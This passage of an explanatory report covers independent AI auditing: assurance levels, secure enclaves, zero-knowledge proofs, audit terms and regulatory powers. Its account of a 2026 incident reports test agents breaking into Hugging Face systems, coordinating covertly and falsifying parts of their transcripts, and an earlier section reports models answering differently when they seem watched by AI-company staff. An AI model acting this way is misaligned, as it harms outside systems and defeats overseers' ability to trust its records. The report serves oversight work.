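Assurance labels can mislead people who don't know what they mean. A salesperson may advertise "AI Assurance Level 1" (AAL-1) to a customer who doesn't know that it is the lowest of four levels. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more broadly that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

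Defenders of levels reply that readers are worse off without them, because "independently audited" could then mean anything from three weeks of queries to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues also want each report to state its assumptions, and its findings to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. This argument supports publishing a level together with its assumptions, but it is a poor defence of a website that shows only "AAL-2".

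Two auditors may also mean different things by the same level. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), the journalist Jacek Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. He also describes Transluce research in which frontier models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An honest company could therefore give an auditor full access and still pass on a misleading result.

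### Are there enough auditors?

Audits at the upper levels need people who understand AI, computer security, hardware and company management, and who don't depend on the companies they audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work.

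Brundage and colleagues would address the shortage by having a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations, and by automating routine checks. They also propose accrediting auditors by tier and specialism, with a separate body to inspect their work. Organisations could then start with narrow tasks, but experienced auditors would still take time to develop. During long engagements, auditors may also come to see things as the company does. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

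AAL-3 requires this kind of long engagement, so its rules on outside payment and on a body that can inspect the audit are as important as its deeper access. Until enough auditors can meet those rules, a company would do better to commission a sound AAL-1 audit than a weak one labelled AAL-3.

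## Giving auditors deep access without exposing secrets

The deeper an auditor looks into a model, the more its developer stands to lose if something leaks. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably contain this risk. But no single safeguard works for every kind of access, because each kind exposes different secrets.

### What could leak

The following list combines risks described by Charnock and colleagues with those described in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025).

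| Access | What could leak |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of possible words | The model's size and parts of its design |
| Fine-tuning, direct access to filters | Ways to get past the safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | Help with a real attack |
| Weights | The whole model |
| Training data and usage logs | Personal data, expensive datasets |
| Training records, interviews | Methods that an auditor could carry to a rival |

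Researchers have shown that even a model's word probabilities can reveal the width of its hidden layers. Such details are commercially valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better model designs, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Know-how is harder to protect than files because an auditor who works for several developers may pass it on unintentionally.

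Some secrets deserve less protection than others. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may also hide its training data to avoid copyright claims or to conceal that it mishandled the data. If a company refuses access, the auditor should ask what harm the company fears and whether a safeguard would prevent it.

### The auditor's own secrets

Auditors have reasons to hide their tests from the company. If test questions end up in a model's training data, a good score no longer shows what the model can do. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Tests on weapons or cyberattacks may also contain dangerous information.

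An auditor's method can be as sensitive as its questions. Suppose the provider of the hiring tool learns that an auditor will swap the first names on résumés. It could delete first names before ranking and leave in other signs of sex, such as membership of a women's sports team. The tool would pass without becoming much fairer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected the official emissions test and changed how they ran. An AI company usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need to detect one.

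Auditors usually send questions through the company's API, where the company can read them. Some companies promise not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify this. They call this a *mutual privacy problem*, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

Keeping the tests secret from the company can also make an audit less effective. In 2023, after an outside audit of one of Anthropic's models, the company's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give auditors more information about the model than give the company more information about the tests. An auditor could also run the secret tests first, record the results, and only then ask the company's engineers for help.

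### Interfaces, locked rooms and separate teams

A developer can protect the weights by keeping them on its own servers and giving the auditor an interface that returns only selected signals, such as the activations of one layer. The developer can see every request. The auditor has to trust that the signals are genuine and come from the right model, and the developer has to trust that the auditor won't use them to reconstruct its design, though it can limit the number of queries.

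Through a fixed interface, auditors can ask only the questions its builders expected. PySyft, open-source software built by the non-profit OpenMined, lets auditors write their own. The auditor receives made-up data in the same format as the real data and uses it to write a program. The company reads the program and, if it agrees, runs it on the real data and returns the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how outside researchers used PySyft at the video platform Dailymotion. The researchers found, without seeing the underlying records, that the platform's algorithm did not disproportionately recommend highly suggestive videos. But Dailymotion had to approve the question, and the researchers had to trust that the records were complete.

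*On-site work* suits material that is too sensitive to send. The auditor reads it in a company office or on a monitored company device, using an account that expires. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a strict version at US government data centres. Researchers leave their electronics outside and write their analysis at a secure computer, and staff send them the results later, after a review. Working on site makes it hard to copy files, but the company can watch everything the auditor does, so it suits tests that must be kept secret from the company poorly.

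Companies considering a merger use *clean rooms*, which are closed-off physical or digital spaces for sensitive files, and *clean teams*. Members of a clean team may read the files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Similarly, auditors who read one AI developer's training methods could stay off audits of its rivals for a year or two. The developer would have to trust the auditors and their employer to follow this restriction.

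The lead auditor can also *split the audit*, so that one team sees the filters, another sees the training data, and nobody can leak everything. Brundage and colleagues list this among existing practices. But every team may miss a fault that arises from the combination of parts, so the lead auditor needs enough detail from each team to notice conflicts between their findings.

Contracts support all of these arrangements by setting confidentiality duties, liability, professional penalties and publication terms. They can deter leaks and provide compensation, but they can't retrieve stolen weights.

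### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's operator can't read it. An auditor and a developer can use one to run secret tests on a secret model. In outline, it works like this:

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a *hash* of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes.
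2. The chip signs the list of hashes with a key derived from a secret that its manufacturer built into it. This signed report is called an *attestation*.
3. Both parties check the signature and compare the hashes with those of software they have inspected.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the tests, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the code that both have approved, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

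The auditor learns the results but not the weights, and the developer doesn't see the tests. Both have to trust the chip's manufacturer to protect its keys and not to conspire with the cloud company. They also have to trust that the software has no serious flaws, though researchers have broken earlier enclaves.

Step 3 is difficult if the code is secret, because hidden code could send the tests to the developer. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. None of these functions can send data out, so neither side needs to read every line.

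#### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tried the procedure in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the code and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

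The test was tiny and involved no secrets. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's data. The institute's researcher could see the model's design, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. The pilot therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but not that either would trust an enclave with something valuable.

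#### The 2026 pilot

Google DeepMind went further in a pilot it announced in August 2026, putting the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, into an enclave on Google's cloud. The auditing organisation AVERI tested the model there with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts.

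*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the announcement, says Google can "cryptographically verify" that both sides' secrets stay private. The technical report by Trask and colleagues is more cautious. The parties could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the agreed list, because replacing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matches the published source, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation.

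Google was therefore the company under test and the cloud provider, and it also took part in the verification. This arrangement protects well against accidental leaks into training data, but less well against a company determined to cheat. Using a different cloud provider and an independent verifier would make it stronger.

The pilot protected the auditors' prompts, but AVERI used it to collect and judge the model's answers, which needs only black-box access. Code in an enclave could in principle also read the model's activations, if the developer approved it.

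#### What enclaves cost

Estimates of how much an enclave slows a model down vary widely:

| Study | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One Nvidia H100 | 15–17% at a fixed request rate |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Up to eight Nvidia B200s | 1–3% if well configured, 30–40% with standard settings |

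Wang and colleagues themselves report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed, which gives the extra capacity an operator would need to make up the loss.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, explain much of the variation. Encryption hardly affects the calculations, but it slows communication between processors, and better software can avoid much of this slowdown. Their largest tests used models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but all on one machine. They assumed the enclave was secure and did not measure start-up or attestation.

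This slowdown is minor for an audit. Even if an enclave needed 20% more time, a ten-hour test would take only twelve hours. Trask and colleagues say the main bottlenecks are now legal agreements and code review. The largest models pose a further problem because they run on many machines at once, and the timing of messages between those machines might leak information.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. The company first publishes a *commitment* to its weights. This is a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about the weights, but the company can't later match it to different ones. With each answer, the company supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proof, and they need to trust only the mathematics and the software,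 not the company or a chip manufacturer.

These proofs protect the weights but not the auditor's tests, because the company runs the model and sees the questions. A valid proof is also not evidence of quality, since a biased model's answer can have one too.

Until recently, these proofs were too slow for most purposes. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method does the equivalent work in milliseconds, but its proof includes some of the model's weights, so it isn't suitable when all the weights must stay secret.

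*Sable* (2026) compares newer systems by proving time per parameter and per token (a word or part of one). zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second, Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a 32-billion-parameter model, and a system called FlashProve takes 0.56. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware. FlashProve hides the model's weights, which Sable doesn't yet do.

The comparison of men and women in an earlier section requires 3,350 résumés. If each is 1,000 tokens long and the model uses 32 billion parameters per token, proofs for all of them would take about 37 days at zkLLM's rate and 17 hours at FlashProve's. These estimates assume that the rates hold for other models, and FlashProve's rate comes from short texts. Still, proofs for a limited audit of a mid-sized model now look practical, although proofs for every answer of a busy commercial service would take far more computation.

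### Is the audited model the one in use?

A company could pass an audit with a cautious model and then sell a less cautious one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This makes honest mistakes easier to spot, but a dishonest company could put the audited version's identifier on a different model.

There are three stronger options:

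- **A model signature.** The developer publishes a signed hash of the weights. Anyone who has the weights can check that they match, but a customer who uses an API never sees them.
- **Hardware attestation.** The model runs in an enclave, which reports the hash of whatever it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the audit in an enclave too and publishing the results in a public registry, so that users can check that they are dealing with the audited model.
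- **A certificate attached to each output.** The company sends a zero-knowledge proof with every answer. In *NanoZK* (2026), the recipient also checks that the commitment belongs to the announced model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is designed for commercial APIs, fixes the weights when the company publishes the model.

#### An exchange between provider, auditor and employer

Suppose the provider of the hiring tool runs the language model on its own servers. With hardware attestation, the exchange could go as follows:

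1. The provider puts the model, parser, instructions and scoring formula into one package, which has the hash F.
2. The auditor tests the package in an enclave. The chip signs a report that contains F and the hashes of the test code and the results.
3. The auditor publishes F in a registry with the date, the findings and the range of cut-off scores tested.
4. Before sending any résumés, the employer's software sends a random number to the provider's live enclave. The enclave returns a signed report with that number and the hash of the package it is running. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.
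5. The employer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with F. If they match, it sends the résumés through an encrypted channel that ends inside that enclave. If they don't, it stops and alerts someone.

The employer can confirm that it is using the audited package without learning anything about the weights. It must still check its own cut-off and job description, which are not in the package. Any change to the package changes the hash, whether it is a spelling correction in the instructions or a new model, so the provider and auditor need a quick way to approve small updates.

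The exchange gets harder if the provider uses another company's model through an API, as the hiring tool in earlier sections does. F then covers only the provider's own code. The model developer would also have to run an enclave, and the provider's software would have to check the developer's attestation before every session. A small provider has little power to demand this.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifiable audits among the problems researchers have yet to solve. Until such audits are routine, employers and auditors have to rely on notice of version changes and spot checks through a customer's account.

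### What works today

| Safeguard | Ready for use | Still research |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Word probabilities, fine-tuning, selected activations | Automatic detection of attempts to reconstruct the model |
| On-site work, clean teams, split audits | Training records, filters, source code | Nothing technical, but AI auditors need experience with them |
| Secure enclave | Secret tests on a model that fits on one machine | Models spread over many machines, fully checkable code |
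| Zero-knowledge proof | Trials on small and mid-sized models | Proofs for every answer of a large commercial service |
| Matching audited and live models | Signatures, for those who have the weights | Routine attestation across several companies |

The higher assurance levels depend partly on the items in the last column. For now, an auditor who wants both deep access and secret questions will probably have to combine several safeguards. They could run the secret questions in an enclave, study activations through an interface using questions they don't mind revealing, and read the training records on the company's premises.

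## Negotiating scope, time and publication with a developer

Technical safeguards reduce a developer's risk in giving outsiders access, but they don't oblige it to do so. Most outside reviews of frontier models are voluntary, so reviewers have to negotiate their terms with the company they will examine.

### Six terms to settle

| Term | Weak form | Strong form | Sign of trouble in a report |
|---|---|---|---|
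| Who sets the questions | The developer, and everything else is off limits | The reviewer, who can add questions as evidence comes in | No mention of who chose the questions or which ones they left out |
| Which models and records | A selection by the developer | Every model involved, and records that the reviewer can search directly | No explanation of how anyone selected the records |
| How long | A few days, fixed before anyone knows how much there is to read | Enough time for the material, with a right to extend | Thousands of records, few days, and no word on how much people read themselves |
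| Who pays | The developer, which can also withhold future work | A pooled or public fund that pays whatever the findings | No statement about fees, free services, job talks or earlier contracts |
| Who may redact | The developer, for anything not yet public | The developer, for kinds of secret listed beforehand, with an outsider to settle disputes | No statement about cuts |
| Who may publish | The developer approves the text | The reviewer publishes on an agreed date, after the developer has had time to comment | Only the company's own summary appears |

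Few reviewers will get the strong form of all six terms. A reviewer who has to compromise should at least insist on the right to describe the terms in the report, so that readers can judge the weaknesses for themselves.

The developer usually chooses the reviewer too, which strengthens its position on every term because it can invite someone else next time. It can also turn a reviewer down. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

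### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR then called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower investigation. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail.

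The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the hacking test had contributed. The first six resembled questions that METR had proposed publicly. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a reasonable question, but its answer could shift some blame from the model to the test.

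The reviewers were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They received a copy of about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

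About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which the reviewers could not query. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a defensible security measure, but it meant the reviewers could read what the model had done without being able to test an explanation by changing the conditions and rerunning the model.

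#### What the reviewers could establish

The reviewers concluded that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The reviewers could put the main events in order, show how the agents had divided up the work, and document that some had falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

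They also checked whether they had enough of the records to support these findings. They took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action behind each one in their transcripts. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that they could see slightly more than 90% of it. Without such a check, readers would have to take the company's word that the records were complete.

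They could do this only because of the later visits. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it added 1,196 transcripts, found by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during that last visit (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the reviewers might have published a substantially wrong account without knowing it.

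#### What they could not establish

| Open question | Why it stayed open |
|---|---|
| Did something in training lead to this behaviour? | Outside the agreed questions |
| Was the attack part of a wider pattern? | Outside the agreed questions, and the agreed dates excluded similar message boards that agents had used since May |
| Did OpenAI respond well, and will its fixes work? | Outside the agreed questions |
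| What did agents do in OpenAI's own systems after 13 July? | Outside the agreed dates |
| Would the main model do something worse in other circumstances? | Outside the agreed questions, and the reviewers couldn't query the model |
| Did agents delete any messages? | OpenAI copied the board after agents had gained administrator rights. The reviewers thought deletion unlikely but couldn't rule it out |

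Most of these gaps come from the agreement and would have remained even if the reviewers had stayed for a month. The third is particularly important because, according to Jackson and Ford, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, weeks before the attack. An investigation would obviously ask whether the company should have acted then, but nobody independent had permission to answer that question.

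The reviewers also had too little time to read every transcript. To read all the new ones on the last two-day visit, each reviewer would have had to read about 200 a day, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made mistakes that the reviewers missed for some time, and its analysis often reflected the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The reviewers found no case of it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

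A rival company's model would not have had this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would probably have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor. An *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, could have run on OpenAI's own machines. Future agreements could provide for using one, at least as a second opinion.

#### Redaction and payment

The reviewers had secured the right to give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also cut some details about how it had trained and used the main model.

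The report opens with a statement that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI may have made other cuts, but readers know that the reviewers didn't think they affected the conclusions. A reviewer who can't honestly make such a statement can warn readers by leaving it out.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the reviewers revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR admits in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

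METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 in free API credits, and OpenAI set the limit on how fast METR could spend them. The limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. A reviewer can refuse payment and still depend on the developer for computing power, data and future invitations.

METR thinks the exercise set an excellent precedent and thanks OpenAI for sharing so much during a busy period. Jackson and Ford also give OpenAI some credit, but object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Both assessments are fair. The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it contains almost no information about OpenAI's conduct, so citing it as an independent review of how the company handled the incident is an abstraction error.

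Cotra herself wrote that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily. The reviewers had no subpoena power, unlike Alabama's attorney general, who sent OpenAI a subpoena over the same incident in the week the report came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The dispute over who controls publication

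In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Stan's summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), gives these dates and the companies' replies.

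The companies worry that evaluators who work on their premises could take secrets to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't apply to all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

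The worry about secrets is reasonable, because no one can make an evaluator forget a training method. But letting the company approve the whole text goes much further than protecting secrets requires. A right to remove listed secrets would protect the method without letting the company delete an embarrassing finding. Anthropic's reason for treating newcomers differently is weaker still. If a new evaluator misunderstands a model, the company can send corrections or publish a reply.

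Even a narrow right to redact would cause arguments. Another person told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. Details of how a company trained a model, for example, may explain why the model is dangerous and also help a rival build one. The contract should name someone outside both organisations who can read the disputed passage and decide. If a passage must be removed, the evaluator should be free to describe its subject and say whether it affected the conclusions, as METR did.

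Reuters also reports that the companies and evaluators were discussing two measures to prevent leaks. In the first, company staff would watch embedded teams at work. That could discourage employees from speaking frankly, and it would show the company how the evaluators test its models. The second would stop evaluators from working at two AI companies at the same time. This resembles the clean teams described earlier and is easier to justify, but it would reduce an already small supply of evaluators. It could also leave a small evaluation firm dependent on a single client.

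### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside an AI company for a longer period, with access close to an employee's. Amodei and Altman both offered in September to host such evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announces Anthropic's first arrangement, which will be led by Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. It describes how embedded evaluators, unlike other outsiders, could watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff directly. Because Anthropic keeps a right to approve reports by new evaluators, readers of Faculty's first reports should check whether Anthropic used it.

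The AI Evaluator Forum answered these offers with the open letter mentioned earlier. Besides insider-level access and protection from retaliation, it asked for freedom to publish and direct access to the company's board. It also wanted each company to host evaluators with different specialities and points of view, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Dozens of people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The forum's members include METR and other organisations that would do this work and so stand to benefit. But access to the board is valuable regardless of their interests, because an evaluator who finds that managers ignored a warning needs to be able to report it to someone else.

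#### Who pays, and who counts as independent

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for independent evaluations, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for these evaluations. Anthropic notes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose some of that work if it published a report that frightened them.

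Pooled funding would weaken the link between one company and its evaluator. It could be run through an industry standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the plan to an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modelled his proposal on the industry-run body that oversees US stockbrokers. But if the companies controlled the body together, evaluators would still depend on the industry.

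*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics have attacked non-profit evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Government evaluators aren't clearly independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's centre for AI standards, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Every source of money or staff has interests, so an evaluation report should disclose them all. Two evaluators with different backers are better than one for an important decision.

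#### Whether staff can talk

An embedded evaluator learns a lot from talking with employees, but this depends on employees feeling safe to talk. A company might dismiss a researcher for mishandling confidential information, and the researcher might say the real reason was a frank conversation with an evaluator.

Outsiders may have no way to tell who is right. Either way, the remaining employees will have a reason to be careful around evaluators. Before the work starts, the company should tell its staff in writing what they may share with an evaluator and promise not to punish them for sharing it.

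### A few insiders or many outsiders?

A company that hosts one embedded team may think it has done enough. The opposite approach is to let many outsiders test a model, each with little access.

Only embedded evaluators can examine some of the most serious risks. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, so outside researchers with API accounts would have learned nothing about it. But an embedded team is small, the company selects it, and its members may come to share the company's outlook. Nobody else can repeat work based on secret records, so the team's mistakes may go unnoticed.

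Outsiders can disagree with one another in public and check each other's results. They also bring knowledge that a small team lacks, such as how a model behaves in Urdu or in a pharmacy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a fault and each of twenty outside groups has a 5% chance. If the groups work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This advantage disappears if all twenty run the same test, or if the fault is in an unreleased model, where each group's chance is zero.

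Outsiders can have deep access to open-weight models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, argues in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that these models are especially valuable to researchers, who can modify and study them more freely than closed ones. So he worries about losing access to Chinese models. But findings about an open model may not hold for the closed model inside a particular product.

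Embedded evaluators should examine training, unreleased models and the company's decisions, while outsiders are better placed to study how released products treat different people. A developer that can offer only a little of each kind of access should first let outsiders test its released products and publish without permission, because this burdens it least. It should then use its embedded places to examine what outsiders can't access. Embedded teams can make their work easier to check by publishing their test methods, so that others can repeat the tests on a released model.

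### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes outside assessment. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

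An audit needs a claim or standard to check against, but under these dates the companies have to hire their auditors a month before their own standards are due. An auditor could usefully spend that month criticising a draft. But if it helps to write the standards and then checks the company against them, it will be judging its own work.

There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract for a small review with no end date. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can see that the definitions are missing.

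A commitment to hire an auditor still gives the auditor some bargaining power, because a company with a public deadline will find it harder to walk away from the talks than one merely considering a review. Auditors who receive an offer before 31 December could use that power to ask for the right to publish their scope, exclusions and redactions. If all six companies had to accept that term, customers could at least compare what each had allowed its auditor to see.

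## What regulators may demand to see

METR had to accept OpenAI's terms because it had no legal right to investigate. Regulators can often force a company to cooperate, but only as far as a particular law allows. The laws differ in which documents, models and incidents they cover.

### From the regulator's task to the evidence

To check *compliance*, a regulator compares what a company did with what the law or the company's own published safety rules required. For this it needs dated test results, approval records and logs. To investigate an *incident*, it needs to question staff and see records made before anyone knew they would matter, such as transcripts, alerts and internal messages. To decide whether to *restrict a model*, it needs to know what the model is likely to do next, so someone has to test the current version and any proposed fix.

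| How evidence arrives | Who selects it | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reports | The company, on topics set by law | Learning that something has happened | The company judges whether an event is serious enough to report |
| Documents on request | The regulator | Reconstructing decisions | The regulator has to know what to ask for |
| Direct testing | The regulator or its experts | Checking claims about the current model | Reveals little about past decisions |
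| Audits by others | The auditor, within an agreed scope | Regular checks of many companies | Depends on the auditor's independence |

Most investigations need more than one of these. For example, a report could have alerted a regulator to the Hugging Face attack, but only internal records could show whether OpenAI should have acted on the warning sign in May.

### The EU's powers over model developers

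Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office could only engage with them informally until 2 August 2026, but has since been able to compel them, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request the documents developers must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they say.

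Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a *systemic risk* (roughly, a large-scale risk from the most capable models), without requesting documents first. In both cases it must consult a board of representatives from the member states beforehand. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

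For these evaluations, the Commission may request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API normally gives black-box access, and source code doesn't include the model's weights. The wording could cover access to weights, activations and fine-tuning but mentions none of them, so a developer could dispute whether such access is "appropriate". The Act requires the Commission to adopt further rules setting out the detailed arrangements.

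The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). If these don't resolve its concerns, it can use its formal powers to request documents, test models and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. Fines for breaking the Act itself can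 reach 3% of annual turnover.

A national authority checking the hiring tool would probably start with the system provider. If the provider built its product on another company's model, it may not have the information the authority needs. The authority can then ask the AI Office to obtain it from the model developer. Developers that sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) agree to supply model documentation for this purpose, along with any additional information the authority needs for its supervision.

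The route is for cases where the information is strictly necessary, in particular for judging a high-risk system whose provider didn't make the model. An authority should therefore explain which finding depends on the missing information. "We need to know how the model works" is a weak reason. A better one is that the hiring tool's rankings changed on 3 March and the authority needs to know whether the developer updated the model that day.

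### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

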